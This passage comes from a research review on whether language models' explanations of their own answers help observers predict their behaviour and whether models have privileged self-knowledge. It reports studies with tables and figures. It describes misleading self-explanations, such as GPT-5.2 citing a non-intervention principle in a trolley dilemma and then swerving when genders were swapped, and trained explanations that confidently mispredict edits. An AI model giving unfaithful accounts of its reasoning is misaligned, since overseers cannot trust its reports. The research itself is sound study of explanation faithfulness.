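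NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the dilemmas about pedestrians, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (−30.4%). On BBQ, the social bias questions that Matton and colleagues used, it was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The high scores come from descriptions that list separate facts about a person, so they may not carry over to film reviews.

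Some of the gain also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When a model's two answers were the same, the predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. But an observer who always predicted "no change" would never make this mistake, so an explanation could help here just by making the first answer look well founded. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often and also gained less, about 5 points compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Their figures correspond to an NSG of roughly 24%, which is probably a better guide to what a capable observer learns.

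Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. All five predictors relied on this principle and expected it to drive straight on again when the researchers swapped the genders, but it swerved into the men.

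That explanation is misleading, but the 5% to 15% rate probably includes some that aren't. An explanation can meet the definition even if no predictor was right before reading it, so the rate also includes cases that were hard to predict anyway. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that most of these failures reflect difficulty in describing complicated judgments, not an attempt to hide bias.

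### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's behaviour without describing how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model predicts that an employee will quit and cites low pay. Low pay is a sensible reason to expect someone to quit, so the model may well give a different answer for a better-paid employee. The explanation would then help an observer predict that change, even if the explanation was only a plausible justification produced after the fact.

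To test this possibility, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's processing. They used the three best models from each family and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with borrowed explanations |
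|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged self-knowledge, or information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. Access to hidden reasoning text can't fully explain the advantage, since the Gemma models don't write any.

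In the clearest example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's main stated reason was how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's was a combination of pay, rank, age and education. The two models disagreed about a related employee who had more education and had been there longer. All five predictors guessed the model's answer correctly when they read its own explanation and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

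But explanations borrowed from another model kept 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what predictors learned was not specific to the model being explained. The explanations could still be true, because two models that use the same sensible rule can both describe it correctly. However, a high NSG is weak evidence that a model's explanation describes its own reasoning.

The small remaining advantage doesn't require self-observation either. If a model has learned to associate short employment with quitting, that association can influence its answer and, separately, its explanation. The other models also had only one of its answers to work from. A stricter test of self-knowledge would compare the model's explanations with those of someone who had studied thousands of its decisions, who might explain them just as well.

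The source of a rule may not matter to someone who wants to know how a classifier will treat the next application, as long as the rule is accurate. The source matters more when the classifier's actual rule differs from the sensible one, as with the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", because another model's explanation would probably not reveal the difference.

### Word scores put into sentences

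Hong and Roth used the same kind of test to compare attributions with the models' stated reasons. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, GPT-5 mini, predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions.

To write the attribution explanations, Hong and Roth used MExGen to find the sentence and the word that most influenced the first answer, and inserted them into a fixed sentence. In another version, GPT-4o mini rewrote this evidence more fluently. The models also explained their own answers, either in a short justification after the answer or in step-by-step reasoning before it. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly. The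 last column shows a repeat of the Llama 3 test with DeepSeek-R1 as the observer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 observing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Top sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Reason after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
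| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped both observers a great deal. The top sentence helped GPT-5 mini much more than DeepSeek-R1, so its value depends on the observer. Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the three larger ones, with and without explanations added to the training data, and found that only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped.

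These results don't show that single-word scores are useless, because the scores describe what happens when words are removed from the text, and this test never removes any. For the question of who patented an engine in 1805, the top word was "Arthur", from the answer "Arthur Woolf", and that word can hardly help anyone predict the answer to a different question.

The larger gains are also hard to interpret. According to the published prompts, the observer saw both questions and the first answer but not the Wikipedia passage. An explanation that quotes the passage could therefore help by supplying facts the observer lacked, rather than by showing how the model works. In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and without an explanation the observer guessed 1890. The step-by-step reasoning included the fact that the passage covers only an Office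 of Western Medicine, and from this the observer correctly predicted that the model would find no answer.

This could also explain why fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit. The original sentence about Arthur Woolf mentions an invention of 1804 and the patent of 1805, but the rewritten version keeps only the patent. The next question might be about the omitted invention.

Hong and Roth ran two controls. In the first, a random sentence from the passage added 4.5 points for Llama 3, while MExGen's top sentence added 16.9, so the choice of sentence mattered. In the second, the observer used one model's step-by-step reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points for predictions of Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 for predictions of the other two models' answers. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the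 task and a smaller part from information specific to the model, which agrees with the results for borrowed explanations.

### Asking a model what a deletion would do

An experimenter can ask the model to predict its own behaviour, rather than giving an explanation to an observer. For example, the experimenter can ask whether the model's label would change without the word "excellent", then delete the word and check.

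Models that haven't been trained to predict the effect of removing information seem to underestimate it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models that process both pictures and text what they would answer without one of the two. It tried four alternative wordings of the question on two of the models. In 52 of the 64 comparisons, answers changed more often than the models had predicted, and in four they changed less often. The wording still had a large effect on the predictions. On one film dataset, removing a remark that giving the same answer again could be normal raised the median predicted rate of change from 10.3% to 32.0%.

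In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first published in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues added a random hint, such as "Hint: A", to multiple-choice exam questions and recorded Qwen3-8B's answers with and without it. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. The copy got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same records of Qwen's behaviour, was right 58.1% of the time.

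Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 8.9%. The format of its replies may partly explain this low score, because it predicted "no change" more than 90% of the time and was often correct. Training also greatly improved its performance on the simpler question of whether the answer would change, raising its F1 score from 44.4 to 87.0 out of 100.

Li and colleagues see Qwen's advantage over Llama as evidence of privileged access. Llama had the same training examples, so this is a stronger comparison than borrowing a single explanation. However, the deleted text was always a hint planted at the end of a question. A model that has learned to predict when it follows hints may still be unable to predict the effect of deleting "not" from a review.

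### Edits to real conversations

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried a much wider range of edits. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 responses. The program had parameters called "max" and "min", but "max" wasn't the highest value it could return. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

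Each experiment gave a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The answer was "yes" if the edit moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the frequency moved by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues discarded the cases in between and trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of these questions.

The training carried over to a task it hadn't included, in which users described a personal conflict and added their own opinion of who was at fault. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it didn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B never predicted a change before training, and afterwards it predicted only 11% of the changes that occurred.

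Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the test of whether a model predicts itself better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, and separate copies of both on the same data about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four trained versions matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation.

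This conflicts with the result from Li and colleagues, who used nearly the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why. The effect may be fragile, or a model may need more data before it can use self-knowledge on such varied questions. Either way, good predictions about a model don't require self-knowledge, because an outsider with the same evidence can do equally well.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about broader habits, such as whether a model gives in when a user objects. Models' predictions about themselves were no better than their predictions about "capable AI agents in general". A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did.

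Predicting yes or no is also easier than writing a useful reason. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in free text, the explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones. The explanations confidently described specific edits that would supposedly change the behaviour, but were often wrong. Strong observers could already predict fairly well from the conversation alone, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse.
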